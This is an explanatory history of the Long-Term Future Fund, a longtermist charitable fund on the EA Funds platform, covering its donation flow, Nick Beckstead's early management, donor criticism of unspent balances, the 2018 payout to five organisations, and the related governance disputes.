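# The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017–2021: governance, grant write-ups and controversies

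## What the Long-Term Future Fund was and how its money moved

The Long-Term Future Fund was a charitable fund that collected donations, mainly from members of the effective altruism community, and granted them to projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects. It was one of four funds on EA Funds, a donation platform opened in February 2017 by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity registered in Britain and the United States. The other three covered global health, animal welfare and the effective altruism movement. By August 2022 the fund had paid out more than $8.9 million, according to *Long-Term Future Fund*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the community's discussion site. EA Funds closed the fund in 2026 and replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, according to its announcement, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

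EA Funds' *About Effective Altruism Funds* describes effective altruists as people who use "reason and evidence to do the most good they can" with limited resources. They compare causes and charities and try to move money to wherever an extra dollar helps most. Many also hold that future people matter as much as people alive now, and that there may be very many of them. On this view, known as longtermism, preventing an event that could kill everyone or permanently wreck civilisation is very valuable, even if the event is unlikely.

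In December 2020 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund said they aimed to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially from advanced AI and pandemics, and also to promote longtermist ideas. Individual grants were small by the standards of large foundations. Those in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) include $39,000 for videos about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), $26,250 for a one-day meeting on biosecurity, and $30,000 each for several independent researchers.

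### Why a donor might let someone else choose

A pooled donor fund combines many people's gifts for a stated cause and lets a manager or team of managers choose the recipients. Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, compared this to a mutual fund and split a donor's decision into four questions: which problem matters most, which approaches to it are likely to work, which charities carry out those approaches best, and which of those charities have a budget gap that nobody else will fill. Donors answered the first question themselves by picking a fund, since the answer depends largely on values. The other three questions require research and knowledge of what the big funders are about to do, which a person working inside one of them has and a private donor usually lacks.

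People in the community were already delegating this way. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) pointed to a group of donors who deferred to Nick Beckstead, later the fund's first manager, and to a donor lottery that picked one participant at random to allocate everyone's money.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, needed its leadership to approve grants, and Vaughan expected the fund's managers to find projects too small or too urgent to justify that process. Some would also pose more reputational risk than a foundation wanted to take. A pooled fund could pay for these projects. It could also ease a stand-off among small donors, who would each rather wait to see whether others covered a funding gap. The fund did take on this role. Oliver Habryka, one of its later managers, wrote in December 2020 that its light process suited small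 projects and established organisations that others were already evaluating, but not a new organisation that had grown to a budget of $1 million a year, because the managers could not assess its results well enough to justify funding it.

Vaughan also offered a fallback argument. All four of the first funds had managers from Open Philanthropy or its sister organisation GiveWell. A manager who found nothing better could give the money to a charity that Open Philanthropy already supported, and Open Philanthropy could cut its own grant by the same amount. The gift would in effect top up Open Philanthropy's reserves, so it would do at least as much good as the last dollar Open Philanthropy ever spent. But before the platform's three-month trial was over, CEA conceded in *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* (2017) that Open Philanthropy would probably spend its last dollar many decades later.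 This weakened the argument, because the delay added a good deal of risk that a gift to an ordinary recommended charity did not carry.

Nobody had measured whether delegating worked. Sam Deere, who led EA Funds, guessed in December 2019 that most donors who spent little time on research would increase the expected impact of their gifts by using the funds, but acknowledged not being impartial. Deere recommended the funds to fairly experienced donors who could accept that some grants would achieve very little. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a share of their income, still favours delegating. In *Effective Altruism Funds*, it argues that pooled funds with specialist grantmakers are generally the best way to support work on catastrophic risks, because the field changes quickly and impact is hard to measure. Giving What We Can was a CEA project until 2020, so its view is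 not an outsider's.

### From donor to grantee

In early 2019, a donor to the fund went to the EA Funds website, chose how to divide the gift among the funds, and paid CEA, which issued a single tax receipt. The money then belonged to CEA. Vaughan likened the structure to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity in which the donor gives up ownership and keeps only the right to advise on where the money goes. In this case, the fund's managers held that right instead of the donor. A donor who disliked a later grant could complain in public or stop giving, but could not get the money back.

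Some donors gave much more than others. One person gave $250,000 of the first $672,925 that CEA received from 403 donors across the whole platform. In early 2019 an unexpected donation of about $715,000 reached the fund after its application period had closed, and the managers reopened applications for two weeks. The donation equalled more than three quarters of the total value of the grants they then recommended. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues recorded $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

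The $100 now stays in the fund until the managers recommend a grant. At first they had no deadline, and the fund's first manager left most of the money unspent for over a year. As late as August 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) held in *EA Funds* (2018) that managers should generally give when they saw good opportunities rather than on a schedule. CEA moved to a fixed schedule that October, with rounds in November, February and June. In the round that includes our donor's money, the managers take applications for a total of about six weeks, vote independently, and then talk until they agree on a list.

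The managers at this stage were volunteers, mostly with demanding jobs elsewhere, and they were short of time. In their first round, in November 2018, they passed over promising applications because they could not evaluate them before their own deadline. A year later, Habryka (2019) explained that other commitments had left the managers without time to write up their reasons in the usual detail.

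The managers recommend grants, which CEA then has to accept. Deere described due diligence in which CEA's staff confirm that the grant fits the fund's stated scope, look for large potential harms, and make sure that the payment is lawful and serves a charitable purpose. They also need to know that they can make the payment, which is harder when the recipient is a private individual than when it is another charity. CEA's board of trustees then has to approve the grant. Beckstead sat on that board while he managed the fund, as Vaughan disclosed at the launch.

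At the end of 2019 EA Funds had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time staff for all four funds, and they processed around 120 grants a year. Deere estimated that each grant cost CEA roughly $750 and took donated time worth $2,000 to $4,000 from a typical team of four managers. On those figures, evaluation and paperwork for a $10,000 grant, the smallest in the April 2019 round, cost between a quarter and a half of the grant's value.

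CEA paid grants once the trustees agreed to them. In 2018 it called its payment process "highly manual" and planned to handle all grants together once a quarter, so a grantee might wait some weeks to be paid after a favourable decision. Habryka wrote in 2019 that the only conditions were that grantees spend the money on the project they had applied for, "in some fashion", and meet any legal restrictions that CEA imposed.

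There are two totals for April 2019 because CEA did not make every grant the fund's managers recommended. The managers posted their recommendations, totaling $923,150, on the EA Forum while CEA was still checking them (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The official report gives a total of $875,150. The $48,000 difference consists of one grant that CEA declined to make and another that a private donor took over before CEA had decided.

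Funders that work this way seem to refuse few grants at this stage. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also recommends grants to outside funding partners for formal approval, and reports that nearly all grants that reach that point are approved. ARM Fund, a later fund with the same grantmaking team, states in *Our grantmaking process* that almost all approved applications pass due diligence. The legal holder could still have had substantial influence despite a low refusal rate. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), one of the departing managers wrote that CEA's operational limits had come to shape what they would even consider. Grants to individuals, companies and work near politics took the most time and created the most legal risk.

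Vaughan had warned donors in 2017 that the structure also required them to trust CEA's discretion, because CEA did not have a rule for every problem that might arise with a manager. A manager might resign, leave while the fund still held money, or recommend something that did not match the fund's description.

### The organisations around the fund

CEA also ran community events and the EA Forum, where the fund's managers posted their decisions and readers questioned them. EA Funds was an ordinary CEA project until 2020, when CEA hired Jonas Vollmer to lead it. From December 2020 he reported directly to CEA's board, as CEA described in *Giving What We Can and EA Funds now operate independently*. EA Funds stayed within the same legal entity, so CEA held the money throughout.

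CEA also ran EA Grants, a separate programme that gave relatively small sums, usually under $60,000, to individuals and start-up projects (Ross, 2019, *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program*). The fund made similar grants. CEA closed EA Grants in early 2020 and sent applicants to EA Funds instead.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was the fund's first grantee. BERI (2017) said it gave administrative, logistical, technical and occasionally financial support to people trying to reduce existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or its long-term potential. It took on tasks that university researchers could not easily get done through their universities.

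The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) were among the fund's largest early recipients. MIRI, in Berkeley, does research on AI alignment. CFAR, a nonprofit in the same area, runs workshops on clear thinking and decision-making. Both belong to the rationality community, which meets online mainly on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. In July 2018, Beckstead gave MIRI $488,994 and CFAR $174,021 (Beckstead, 2018). The committee that followed him gave MIRI another $50,000 and CFAR another $150,000 in April 2019.

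People in this small community often held more than one role. Matt Fallshaw, who chaired that committee, had helped build and host the original LessWrong and EA Forum websites and had supported the growth of CEA, CFAR and MIRI. He was dividing his time between MIRI and his home in Melbourne.

### The fund's periods, 2017 to 2021

In October 2018, CEA replaced the fund's single manager with a team, which it expected to have more time to vet grants and produce detailed write-ups (*Announcing new EA Funds management teams*). Fallshaw left the following summer, and *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* named Matt Wage as chair (CEA, 2019). EA Funds later appointed a smaller permanent team under Asya Bergal (EA Funds, 2021).

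The fund's grantmaking grew over the same years. The first grant, reported in EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017), was $14,838. The new committee's first round, reported in EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), totaled $95,500, and EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) lists $415,697. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) covers $1.65 million in grants and gives the fund's spending for all of 2020 as $1.4 million. The last report of the period, *December 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021), lists about $2.1 million to 34 grantees.

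| Period | Who decided | How they reported grants |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 to August 2018 | Nick Beckstead alone | A short note on the first grant; for the last ones, a brief joint write-up with a second fund, in which Beckstead referred readers to Open Philanthropy's pages for his views of the grantees |
| October 2018 to July 2019 | Matt Fallshaw (chair), Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu | Brief collective reasons in November 2018; reasons under individual managers' names in April 2019, some of them very long |
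| July 2019 to early 2021 | Matt Wage (chair) and the remaining members; by December 2020 Toner, Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal served with him | Individual write-ups again in August 2019; short explanations in November 2019, for want of time, according to Habryka |
| March to December 2021 | Asya Bergal (chair), Habryka and Gleave, with temporary guest managers | Detailed reports, which grantees saw before publication; by the July report Bergal and colleagues had made public reports optional for grantees |

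## February 2017 to June 2018: one manager and an unspent balance

CEA built EA Funds in less than a month. William MacAskill, a CEA co-founder, publicly proposed the platform on 8 February 2017, and it opened on 28 February as a three-month experiment. CEA was then taking part in Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, and followed its motto of launching "when you're still slightly embarrassed". By the spring, CEA conceded in *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* that a charity with an established name handling large sums of money might have done better to take longer.

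In its *CEA update, February 2017* (2017), the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) set two tests for the experiment: positive feedback from the community and more than $1 million raised in the first quarter. It also thought the managers would need at least $200,000 in the first round to recommend a representative set of grants. When CEA reported in the spring, $672,925 had arrived, about two thirds of the target. CEA nevertheless described this as more than it had expected, and decided before the three months were up to continue the platform. It judged the feedback "positive overall", then added a note that commenters disputed this. Twenty-three donors rated how likely their gift was to do more good through EA Funds than where they would otherwise have given it, and their average answer was 7.6 out of 10.

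Vaughan told donors to the Long-Term Future Fund that its managers could back projects too small, urgent or risky for Open Philanthropy. They could also top up charities where Open Philanthropy limited its share of the budget to avoid becoming the only funder. The fund's web page advised against donating for people who preferred established organisations, because its manager had a record of supporting new ones. CEA aimed to reduce the share of managers from Open Philanthropy to half or less if the experiment continued. It set no deadline for managers to spend the money.

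### Why the managers came from Open Philanthropy

Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, ran the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Community Fund, which supported the effective altruism movement. Lewis Bollard, also of Open Philanthropy, ran the Animal Welfare Fund, and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell ran the Global Health and Development Fund.

CEA's reasoning was partly about the managers' time. Nobody knew how much money the funds would attract. A manager might feel obliged to spend weeks on a small fund, and donors might wait to see whether a fund was large enough to get proper attention before giving. Open Philanthropy's staff already studied these fields, so Vaughan expected them to allocate a small fund well with little extra work. CEA also respected Open Philanthropy and GiveWell more than any other charity evaluators, and valued their staff's knowledge of the grants Open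 Philanthropy was planning.

For several years Beckstead had advised a large private donor and run the EA Giving Group, a donor-advised fund with a minimum gift of $5,000. The fund had been an early funder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations concerned with threats to humanity's survival. EA Funds would let people with much less to give rely on his judgement too.

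Vaughan acknowledged that the arrangement concentrated influence in a few people with similar views, and that it might carry over a large foundation's caution about its reputation. The forum commenter Larks had already asked, "Under what circumstances will the money end up going somewhere different?" This was a particular problem for the Long-Term Future Fund, because Open Philanthropy had recently moved into its field. Open Philanthropy's total grants rose from around $20 million in 2015 to around $100 million in 2016, according to EA Funds' *Why donate to Effective Altruism Funds?* Vaughan admitted at the launch that Open Philanthropy's arrival might make it harder for Beckstead to find promising opportunities.

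People seeking funding had a different worry. One of them wrote in the spring of 2017 that donors were gathering around the new funds, which made fundraising simpler but left nobody else to approach if a manager said no. Another commenter shared the concern but saw a benefit in centralisation, because a bad project can find funding more easily when there are more funders.

### One grant, and then a long wait

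The fund made its only grant of the period three weeks after the launch, to BERI, which Andrew Critch had created to support researchers on existential risk. Critch had asked Beckstead for $50,000. Beckstead explained in the EA Funds payout report that the basic idea made sense, that he knew Critch and believed Critch could carry it out, and that he could check in a year or two whether the grant had helped. He had not looked hard for other funders because he saw himself as a natural first person to ask for funding for a project like this.

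Beckstead gave BERI $14,838.02, which was everything in the fund on 21 March 2017. The EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund supplied the other $35,162 of the $50,000 total. Beckstead noted that this raised complicated questions about whether money from one source merely replaced money from another. If the other two sources would have covered the full amount, donors to the Long-Term Future Fund had in effect left more money in those accounts and given BERI nothing extra.

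In July 2017 Open Philanthropy also awarded BERI $403,890 for its core staff and its work with an AI research centre at Berkeley, according to *BERI — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017), a grant page from Good Ventures, one of Open Philanthropy's backers. That was 27 times what the fund had given four months earlier. The fund had reached BERI first, as CEA had hoped, but Open Philanthropy could evidently pay for the same kind of work on a much larger scale.

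By the time CEA reported the BERI grant in the spring, donors had given the fund $118,342 and signed up to give another $8,151 a month. Donations kept arriving, but Beckstead made no further grants from the fund until the middle of 2018, when a payout emptied both of his funds.

The EA Community Fund also made one grant in this period, $83,264 to an organisation building the effective altruism community in Sweden. In EA Funds' *December 2017* (2017), Beckstead explained that the project had narrowly missed selection by CEA's EA Grants programme. MacAskill had then recommended it based on the organiser's record and a conversation with him. One forum commenter thought this sounded like an old boys' network, but acknowledged that it might not be one. The organiser replied that he had also submitted a project proposal, but agreed that trust and first-hand knowledge of his past work were the main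 factors.

### How often the other funds paid out

Bollard and Hassenfeld also had demanding jobs, but they gave out far more money. The totals below run from the launch to the end of June 2018. The balances come from the EA Funds website in January 2018, and forum users calculated what share of all the money each fund had received was still unspent.

| Fund | Manager | Months with payouts | Total paid | Unallocated balance |
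|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future | Beckstead | March 2017 | $14,838 | $348,167 (95%) |
| EA Community | Beckstead | January 2018 | $83,264 | $206,271 (71%) |
| Animal Welfare | Bollard | April 2017, January 2018, May 2018 | $1,080,000 | $75,109 (18%) |
| Global Health and Development | Hassenfeld | June 2017, September 2017, May 2018 | $1,981,126 | $497,957 (49%) |

None of the funds paid out on a regular timetable. Nine months passed between Bollard's first two payouts, and Hassenfeld's fund had the largest balance of the four in January. But both managers had an obvious default when they found nothing better to fund. EA Funds' *April 2017* (2017) records that Hassenfeld gave $331,126 to the Against Malaria Foundation, in line with GiveWell's standing advice to donors. The following spring he gave $1.5 million to another GiveWell top charity, a deworming programme, for reasons that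 EA Funds' *April 2018* (2018) gives in a few lines. Bollard wrote in EA Funds' *November 2017* (2017) that his own choices had to beat the top charities of Animal Charity Evaluators, which ranks animal charities.

Bollard also found the gaps that CEA had predicted. In his first report, EA Funds' *April 2017* (2017), he wrote that Open Philanthropy already supplied much of the budget of some good animal groups and could not fully fund them. He split $180,000 among nine groups, partly to show donors the kind of work he was likely to support. A year later, EA Funds' *March 2018* (2018) listed $750,000 in grants, with another round promised within a few months. Bollard also worked at Open Philanthropy, so Beckstead's job there cannot fully explain the difference. Beckstead had fewer gaps to fill that Open Philanthropy could not, and he was less willing to spend time looking for them.

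### Stanley's two posts and the cost of waiting

Henry Stanley, who had donated to EA Funds and encouraged others to do so, raised the unspent balances on the forum on 31 January 2018. In *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently* (2018), he listed about $1.1 million across the four funds and objected that nobody had committed to a date for spending it. CEA had told him that managers had wide discretion over timing and tended to make large, infrequent grants, and that it might reconsider this. Stanley pointed out that a donor to the global health fund could instead invest the monthly gift at low risk and donate the total at the end of the year. He was less bothered by the animal fund, because he doubted he could match Bollard's skill in choosing many small grants.

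Commenters raised two more complaints. The first was that inflation was eroding the money, which CEA confirmed it kept as cash. The second was that managers might eventually fund something donors hadn't wanted. Somebody might give to the animal fund expecting it to support vegan advocacy and cultured meat, but two years later the manager might favour research on wild animals. Donors who simply wanted the expert's choice would have no reason to object. But others had given because of what a fund had recently supported, and the longer it waited, the less they could predict from its past grants.

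Stanley returned to the subject on 4 April with a figure for the cost of delay. Effective altruist organisations surveyed in late 2017 had put an average discount of 12% a year on late donations, with larger organisations counting for more in the average. On that figure, an organisation would regard $100 in a year's time as worth about $88 today. Applied to the Long-Term Future Fund's January balance, a year's delay costs

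$348,167 × 0.12 ≈ $41,800.

Treating the 12% as an interest rate instead, and dividing the balance by 1.12, gives a loss of about $37,300. Stanley also suggested government bonds, citing a yield of 1.7% on three-month US Treasury bills. That would have earned about $5,900 over the year, or roughly a seventh of the 12% cost. Investing the money would have been an easy improvement, but if the 12% is right, most of the loss came from not granting the money.

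The $41,800 is the cost of holding the whole sum for a full year, but the fund had received its money in stages. The wait from Stanley's January post to the August 2018 payout was about six and a half months, which at the same rate cost around $22,600 on that balance. Stanley found 12% surprisingly high for a community with so much Open Philanthropy money available. If organisations were less short of cash than their answers implied, the delay did less harm.

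Delay can also be worthwhile if it leads to better grants. At a 12% discount, a grant made a year late has to do about 14% more good per dollar to match one made on time. Later in 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds an update from CEA* defended flexible timing on the grounds that good grants made later were likely to be better than rushed ones, at least for a limited period. This is a fair defence of a manager who is using the time to search, but Beckstead had made clear in April that he was doing little searching for this fund.

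Stanley asked CEA to pay out about every three months, invest whatever was left and be realistic about how much time managers had. He also proposed that, by default, a fund could keep giving to the leading charities in its field until the manager found time to change the list. The CEA employee responsible for EA Funds agreed that many of his points seemed valid and promised a fuller post within a couple of weeks.

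### How large the balance really was

Later posts date these sums inconsistently. The $348,167 balance is from January 2018. Stanley's April post repeated all four January balances to the dollar, evidently without updating them, and Evan Gaensbauer's critical post that July treated them as April figures. Gaensbauer also reported that the fund now had over $1 million, so the balance appeared to have almost tripled since April. The higher figure seems to come from the balances CEA published for the end of March.

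The Long-Term Future Fund's reported March balance was too high. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) explained that its March balances included donations that people had reported but CEA had not yet received, and that several large ones came from people trying out the website. The largest error, more than $500,000, was in the Animal Welfare Fund. That summer, Beckstead recommended grants to use up all the money he managed, including $917,002 from the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's real balance in March was presumably somewhat lower, since donations had continued to arrive after March.

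Even so, the fund had grown a lot since January, and Beckstead later mentioned an influx of cryptocurrency donations. At Stanley's annual rate of 12%, a balance of $917,002 lost about $9,200 in value each month it went unspent.

### Beckstead's explanation in April 2018

In April, Beckstead told donors that he was a few months behind an unpublished schedule and intended to recommend grants using all the available money by 1 July at the latest. After that he expected to make grants about once a year, and each time he would either spend most of the balance or explain why he was holding it. Open Philanthropy funded most of the other grants he recommended, and a round of grants from EA Funds took significant attention away from that much larger job.

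He was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small new projects, such as one or two people working for a year or two, because he had no time to vet them. He worried more about damage to the field than about wasted money. A weak project might represent important ideas badly, survive long after it had failed and block a better one, or do harm in some other way. He therefore expected to support mainly organisations he knew and had funded before, and rarely gave much thought to an unsolicited proposal unless somebody he trusted strongly recommended it.

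This is a reasonable case against careless grants, but it does not explain why one person with no time for vetting should have sole charge of a fund that CEA had promoted as a source of money for new and unusual projects. Beckstead sent small projects to EA Grants, expecting it to have more time for them, but it was short of staff too. One forum user who had followed an application since November 2017 reported that the expected opening date moved back by a month every month. Others on the forum concluded that donors who knew a promising founder could do more good by giving directly.

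Donors also kept giving without knowing how little use the manager had for their money. About a month after the launch, CEA began recommending EA Funds on Giving What We Can's website. At first, CEA did not link to the arguments for this recommendation or make clear that the funds would not suit every donor. Someone who gave in late 2017 could see on the fund's page that it had made one grant, but had no way of knowing that the manager was not looking at most new proposals.

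Beckstead explained the underlying problem more directly in a statement that CEA published later in 2018. He had agreed to manage the funds on the understanding that he would make grants he favoured but could not make through Open Philanthropy, and that this would take little extra time. He found fewer such grants than expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's budget for these areas grew faster than he had foreseen. He could have spent longer looking for more, but thought his time did more good at Open Philanthropy.

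CEA was not watching closely either. Early in 2018 it had moved staff to other projects and made EA Funds a lower priority, so it did less technical work on the site and had fewer regular conversations with the managers. It continued to process grants and planned to return to the platform later in the year. It came to regret not telling the community about the change.

While drafting his April update, Beckstead told CEA that he was interested in stepping down from both funds. The published update read as though he would stay, because he wrote that he was not yet sure when in 2019 he would make the next grants.

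## July to October 2018: a dispute over accountability and a new team of managers

Beckstead had promised to recommend grants by 1 July 2018, but three weeks later donors to the Long-Term Future Fund still did not know where their money was going. On 22 July, Gaensbauer (2018), in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, urged people to stop giving to both of Beckstead's funds until CEA changed how it ran them.

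Gaensbauer did not donate to any of the funds, but he had been asking CEA about them for months. In April a CEA employee told him that neither fund had made a grant since January, and that CEA expected to publish plans for more grants and more frequent updates before July. That month Marek Duda, who was responsible for EA Funds at CEA, promised donors a post within a couple of weeks and listed work in progress, including a display of each fund's balance in near real time. By 22 July, CEA had published neither the plans nor the post. Gaensbauer suspected that its staff had nothing to pass on because nobody had told them anything.

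Gaensbauer also compared the fund's web page with Beckstead's April update. The page discouraged donors who preferred established organisations, because the manager had a record of funding newer ones and this was "likely to continue". Beckstead had written in April that he would mainly support organisations he already knew, but the page had not changed. Gaensbauer argued that the two funds were therefore attracting money that would otherwise have gone to new projects, though he had no figures for the amount.

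Parts of the post were unfair. Gaensbauer warned that most of the money would sit unused for almost two years, because Beckstead had mentioned making grants in 2019. But the April update, which Gaensbauer quoted in full, included a promise to use all of it by July 2018. His comparison with the other two funds was more damaging, because Bollard and Hassenfeld had paid out several times and answered donors on the forum.

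Gaensbauer asked for a public plan from Beckstead or CEA's leadership and for additional managers. He also wanted donors to tell CEA what kinds of projects they hoped to fund. He advised people not to give to either fund until at least one of these things happened.

One commenter worried that readers would remember only that Beckstead was bad, and credited him with directing as much money to AI safety as almost anyone. Another commenter had donated to the Long-Term Future Fund every month for over a year to avoid researching each opportunity. After reading the post, this donor decided to cancel the donations and considered investing the money instead of donating it.

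### Beckstead's first reply

Beckstead replied within a day. He had recently recommended grants that would empty both funds, and he expected CEA to announce them once it finished the paperwork. An influx of cryptocurrency donations had made this a higher priority over the previous few months.

Beckstead had made few grants before then because Open Philanthropy, which had much more money, could pay for most of the ones he wanted. A commenter had already found that, since the launch of EA Funds, Beckstead had been the investigator for Open Philanthropy grants of $2.7 million to CEA and $3.75 million to MIRI. The MIRI grant was about four times the total that the Long-Term Future Fund would soon pay out. The same commenter had warned in 2017 that donations to the funds might add nothing to what charities received, since Open Philanthropy was spending less than its budget and its own staff were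 managing the funds.

For new projects, Beckstead pointed to EA Grants and to BERI, which had invited proposals the month before. He expected that, as these programmes matured, most projects still without funding would lack it because the grantmakers disagreed with them. But EA Grants was closed to applications in July.

He did not plan to change what he funded or how often for now. He agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better if CEA could find a qualified one, and said this was "under consideration right now".

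In August the Centre for Effective Altruism disclosed that it had started looking for Beckstead's successors in late May, and that he had agreed to leave after making his July grants. Beckstead's reply was not false, since the search might have failed, and it was reasonable not to name anyone who had not yet accepted. But donors were deciding that week whether to cancel, and they had good reason to think that the same overstretched manager would keep making grants once a year. CEA could have told them in one sentence that the change Gaensbauer most wanted was already under way. It later regretted waiting until it had "more concrete, positive announcements to make".

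### $1.44 million for five organisations

CEA published the payout reports on 30 July and dated the payment 15 August. Beckstead had chosen the grants from both funds together, and the two reports gave the same reasons.

| Grantee | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Community Fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 | – | $488,994 |
| Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their wealth to charity | – | $393,939 | $393,939 |
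| CEA | $162,537 | $56,061 | $218,598 |
| CFAR | $174,021 | – | $174,021 |
| 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice | $91,450 | $75,818 | $167,268 |
| Total | $917,002 | $525,818 | $1,442,820 |

The reasons took up one paragraph and four bullet points. Beckstead suggested that the organisations use the money to save their employees' time or make them more productive, for example by paying for better electronics or childcare. He thought their work was otherwise much less limited by funding than it used to be, and that such spending would better reflect what their employees' time was worth. They could also raise salaries, or use the money for something else if that seemed better.

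He set the amounts roughly in proportion to the number of staff, with somewhat more for MIRI because donors had shown more interest in the Long-Term Future Fund. This was a quick way to divide the money, but it gave donors no information about which of the five could do the most good with an extra $100,000. He referred readers to Open Philanthropy's pages for his opinions of the organisations, though the links for CEA and 80,000 Hours were missing until a reader noticed. Those pages explained why Open Philanthropy had funded the organisations, but not why donors to EA Funds should give them more.

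An anonymous critic, whose comment another user posted, wondered whether the explanation was "a joke or a calculated insult to the EA community". The critic thought somebody with only a passing knowledge of the best-known organisations could have written it in three minutes, and took the suggestion about childcare as a sign that the field had no room for more money. Gaensbauer disagreed about both childcare and room for funding. He argued that people at small charities often gave up better careers elsewhere, and that good pay and benefits helped to keep them as they gained experience. He also knew of several organisations that wanted money to expand.

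Beckstead's decision to leave out universities caused a separate argument. He believed their regulations made it hard to use grants to save staff time. A philosopher of science objected that universities can use grants to relieve researchers of teaching, as some large European research grants already do, and to buy better equipment. The head of operations at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute supported Beckstead, explaining that Oxford could not pay directly for employees' childcare or raise their salaries above a standard scale. Beckstead had handled the grant from Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest donor. Oxford's rules did prevent spending on childcare, which was Beckstead's own example, but he could have offered universities money to cover teaching.

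### Could donors have chosen these charities themselves?

Gaensbauer pointed out that donors interested in these causes would have thought of all five organisations without help. CEA had promised managers with the time and knowledge to find opportunities that donors would miss. He thought the earlier grants to BERI and the Swedish group had met that promise, because few donors would have come across either. He did not consider the new grants a waste of money, but he thought donors could have given to the same charities sooner, or made their own choice and been happier with it.

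Another commenter concluded that giving to Beckstead's funds was now about as good as giving to Open Philanthropy for the same causes, and added that nobody was asking Open Philanthropy to collect money from small donors. The commenter argued that the best individual gifts should do better than that, partly because a community is healthier when more people make funding decisions.

A donor who had previously worked for CEA explained why delegating still made sense. Beckstead's full-time job was to work out which organisations would do the most good and how much money they needed. He had worked in the area for nearly ten years and could test his views on well-informed colleagues, so the donor was grateful to leave the decision to him. For someone who gives on this basis, it doesn't matter that the grants went to familiar organisations. An expert might examine the whole field and find that the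 best-known charities are the best, but a donor without that knowledge could not have been sure.

But Beckstead had not examined the whole field for this fund, so his choice of five familiar organisations was not evidence that they were better than the new projects he had set aside. Donors could already see which established organisations he favoured from Open Philanthropy's published grants. His knowledge could still have helped donors decide how much money each organisation needed, but he divided the fund's money largely by headcount.

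In August Beckstead gave a better reason for the grants than the payout report had. He told the Centre for Effective Altruism that he had chosen them largely because they let him do what he had most wanted to do at Open Philanthropy but could not, which was to make larger grants to organisations working on effective altruism and global catastrophic risks. If so, the money probably did add to what the five organisations received, and the commenter who feared it would have no effect was too pessimistic. But Beckstead himself thought these organisations were no longer very short of funds, and a new organisation would probably have made better use of the money, as another critic argued.

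CEA largely conceded the point, since managers had not always found the extra opportunities it had expected. It still recommended the funds to people who wanted to save time, but it changed the website to acknowledge that donors with close ties to the community might do better themselves, especially if they knew of a promising early-stage project.

### What the fund's page had led donors to expect

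On 1 August Gaensbauer thanked Beckstead for paying out the money. He asked why CEA had described the funds so differently from how Beckstead ran them, and whether it had ever sent donors a private correction. Beckstead replied the next day about his plans and the wording of the page, but did not mention any such correction.

Beckstead explained that at the launch he had not decided how to split the money between new and established organisations. Since then, EA Grants had started, and he had met fewer new organisations that he wanted to prioritise than he had expected. He accepted that Open Philanthropy's growing funding for established organisations was a reason to fund newer groups instead, but thought the other considerations outweighed it.

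He did not accept that he had promised on the page to concentrate on new organisations. The page described the fund as supporting organisations that worked on humanity's long-term prospects, and listed a variety of groups he had funded before. He thought the natural reading was that donors were giving him money to pass on at his discretion. He regretted the warning to people who preferred established organisations, which he had meant to convey that he might fund many new ones and that this carried risks. In his view, "likely" had been too strong and "may" would have been better. He called it an error he had failed to catch, and regretted a couple of other statements on the page that readers could misread in the same way. He had given a more tentative answer when someone asked him about this at a conference in 2017.

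This is a reasonable defence of the page, where the problem was limited to a few sentences. But CEA's launch posts had also promoted the funds as a source of money for unusual projects, and changing "likely" to "may" would not have corrected that impression. The warning was still on the page in late July, three months after Beckstead's update.

Gaensbauer replied on 4 August that these reasons "more than exonerate" Beckstead from any suggestion of bad faith. His post had not accused Beckstead of it, but some of the comments had, and he apologised for that. He no longer held Beckstead personally responsible for what donors had come to expect. He blamed CEA, which he thought had neither given its technical staff time to keep donors informed nor told them that this was a priority.

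CEA's account of moving staff away from EA Funds supports much of this. But Gaensbauer was rather generous to Beckstead, who wrote the April update himself and left out his interest in stepping down. Gaensbauer also argued that CEA had lost touch with the movement it represented. In *Our mistakes*, CEA later acknowledged the related failing of not being clear enough about which of its projects were meant to represent the wider community's interests.

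### Grants to CEA and its affiliates

CEA and 80,000 Hours together received $385,866, or 27% of the payout. CEA ran the platform and had to approve the grants, and Beckstead was a CEA trustee. He gave nothing to universities directly, but said CEA would use its $162,537 from the Long-Term Future Fund for a new project to expand academic research on global priorities, especially questions related to longtermism.

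One critic thought the brief explanation especially inadequate when the recipient was so close to the grantmaker. The critic did not doubt Beckstead's integrity and called this a matter of "obvious good governance". Gaensbauer was not much troubled by the trusteeship, because CEA had disclosed it from the start. He was more concerned that CEA and 80,000 Hours had received money from both funds, which were supposed to have different criteria. A group that worked only on building the movement might conclude that it had to show an interest in the long-term future to get funding. Beckstead had cited the overlap as part of his reason for paying 80,000 Hours from both funds.

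Donors learned about the connection from the disclosure, but it did not include a second opinion on the grant. The payout report named only Beckstead as having judged whether CEA should receive the money.

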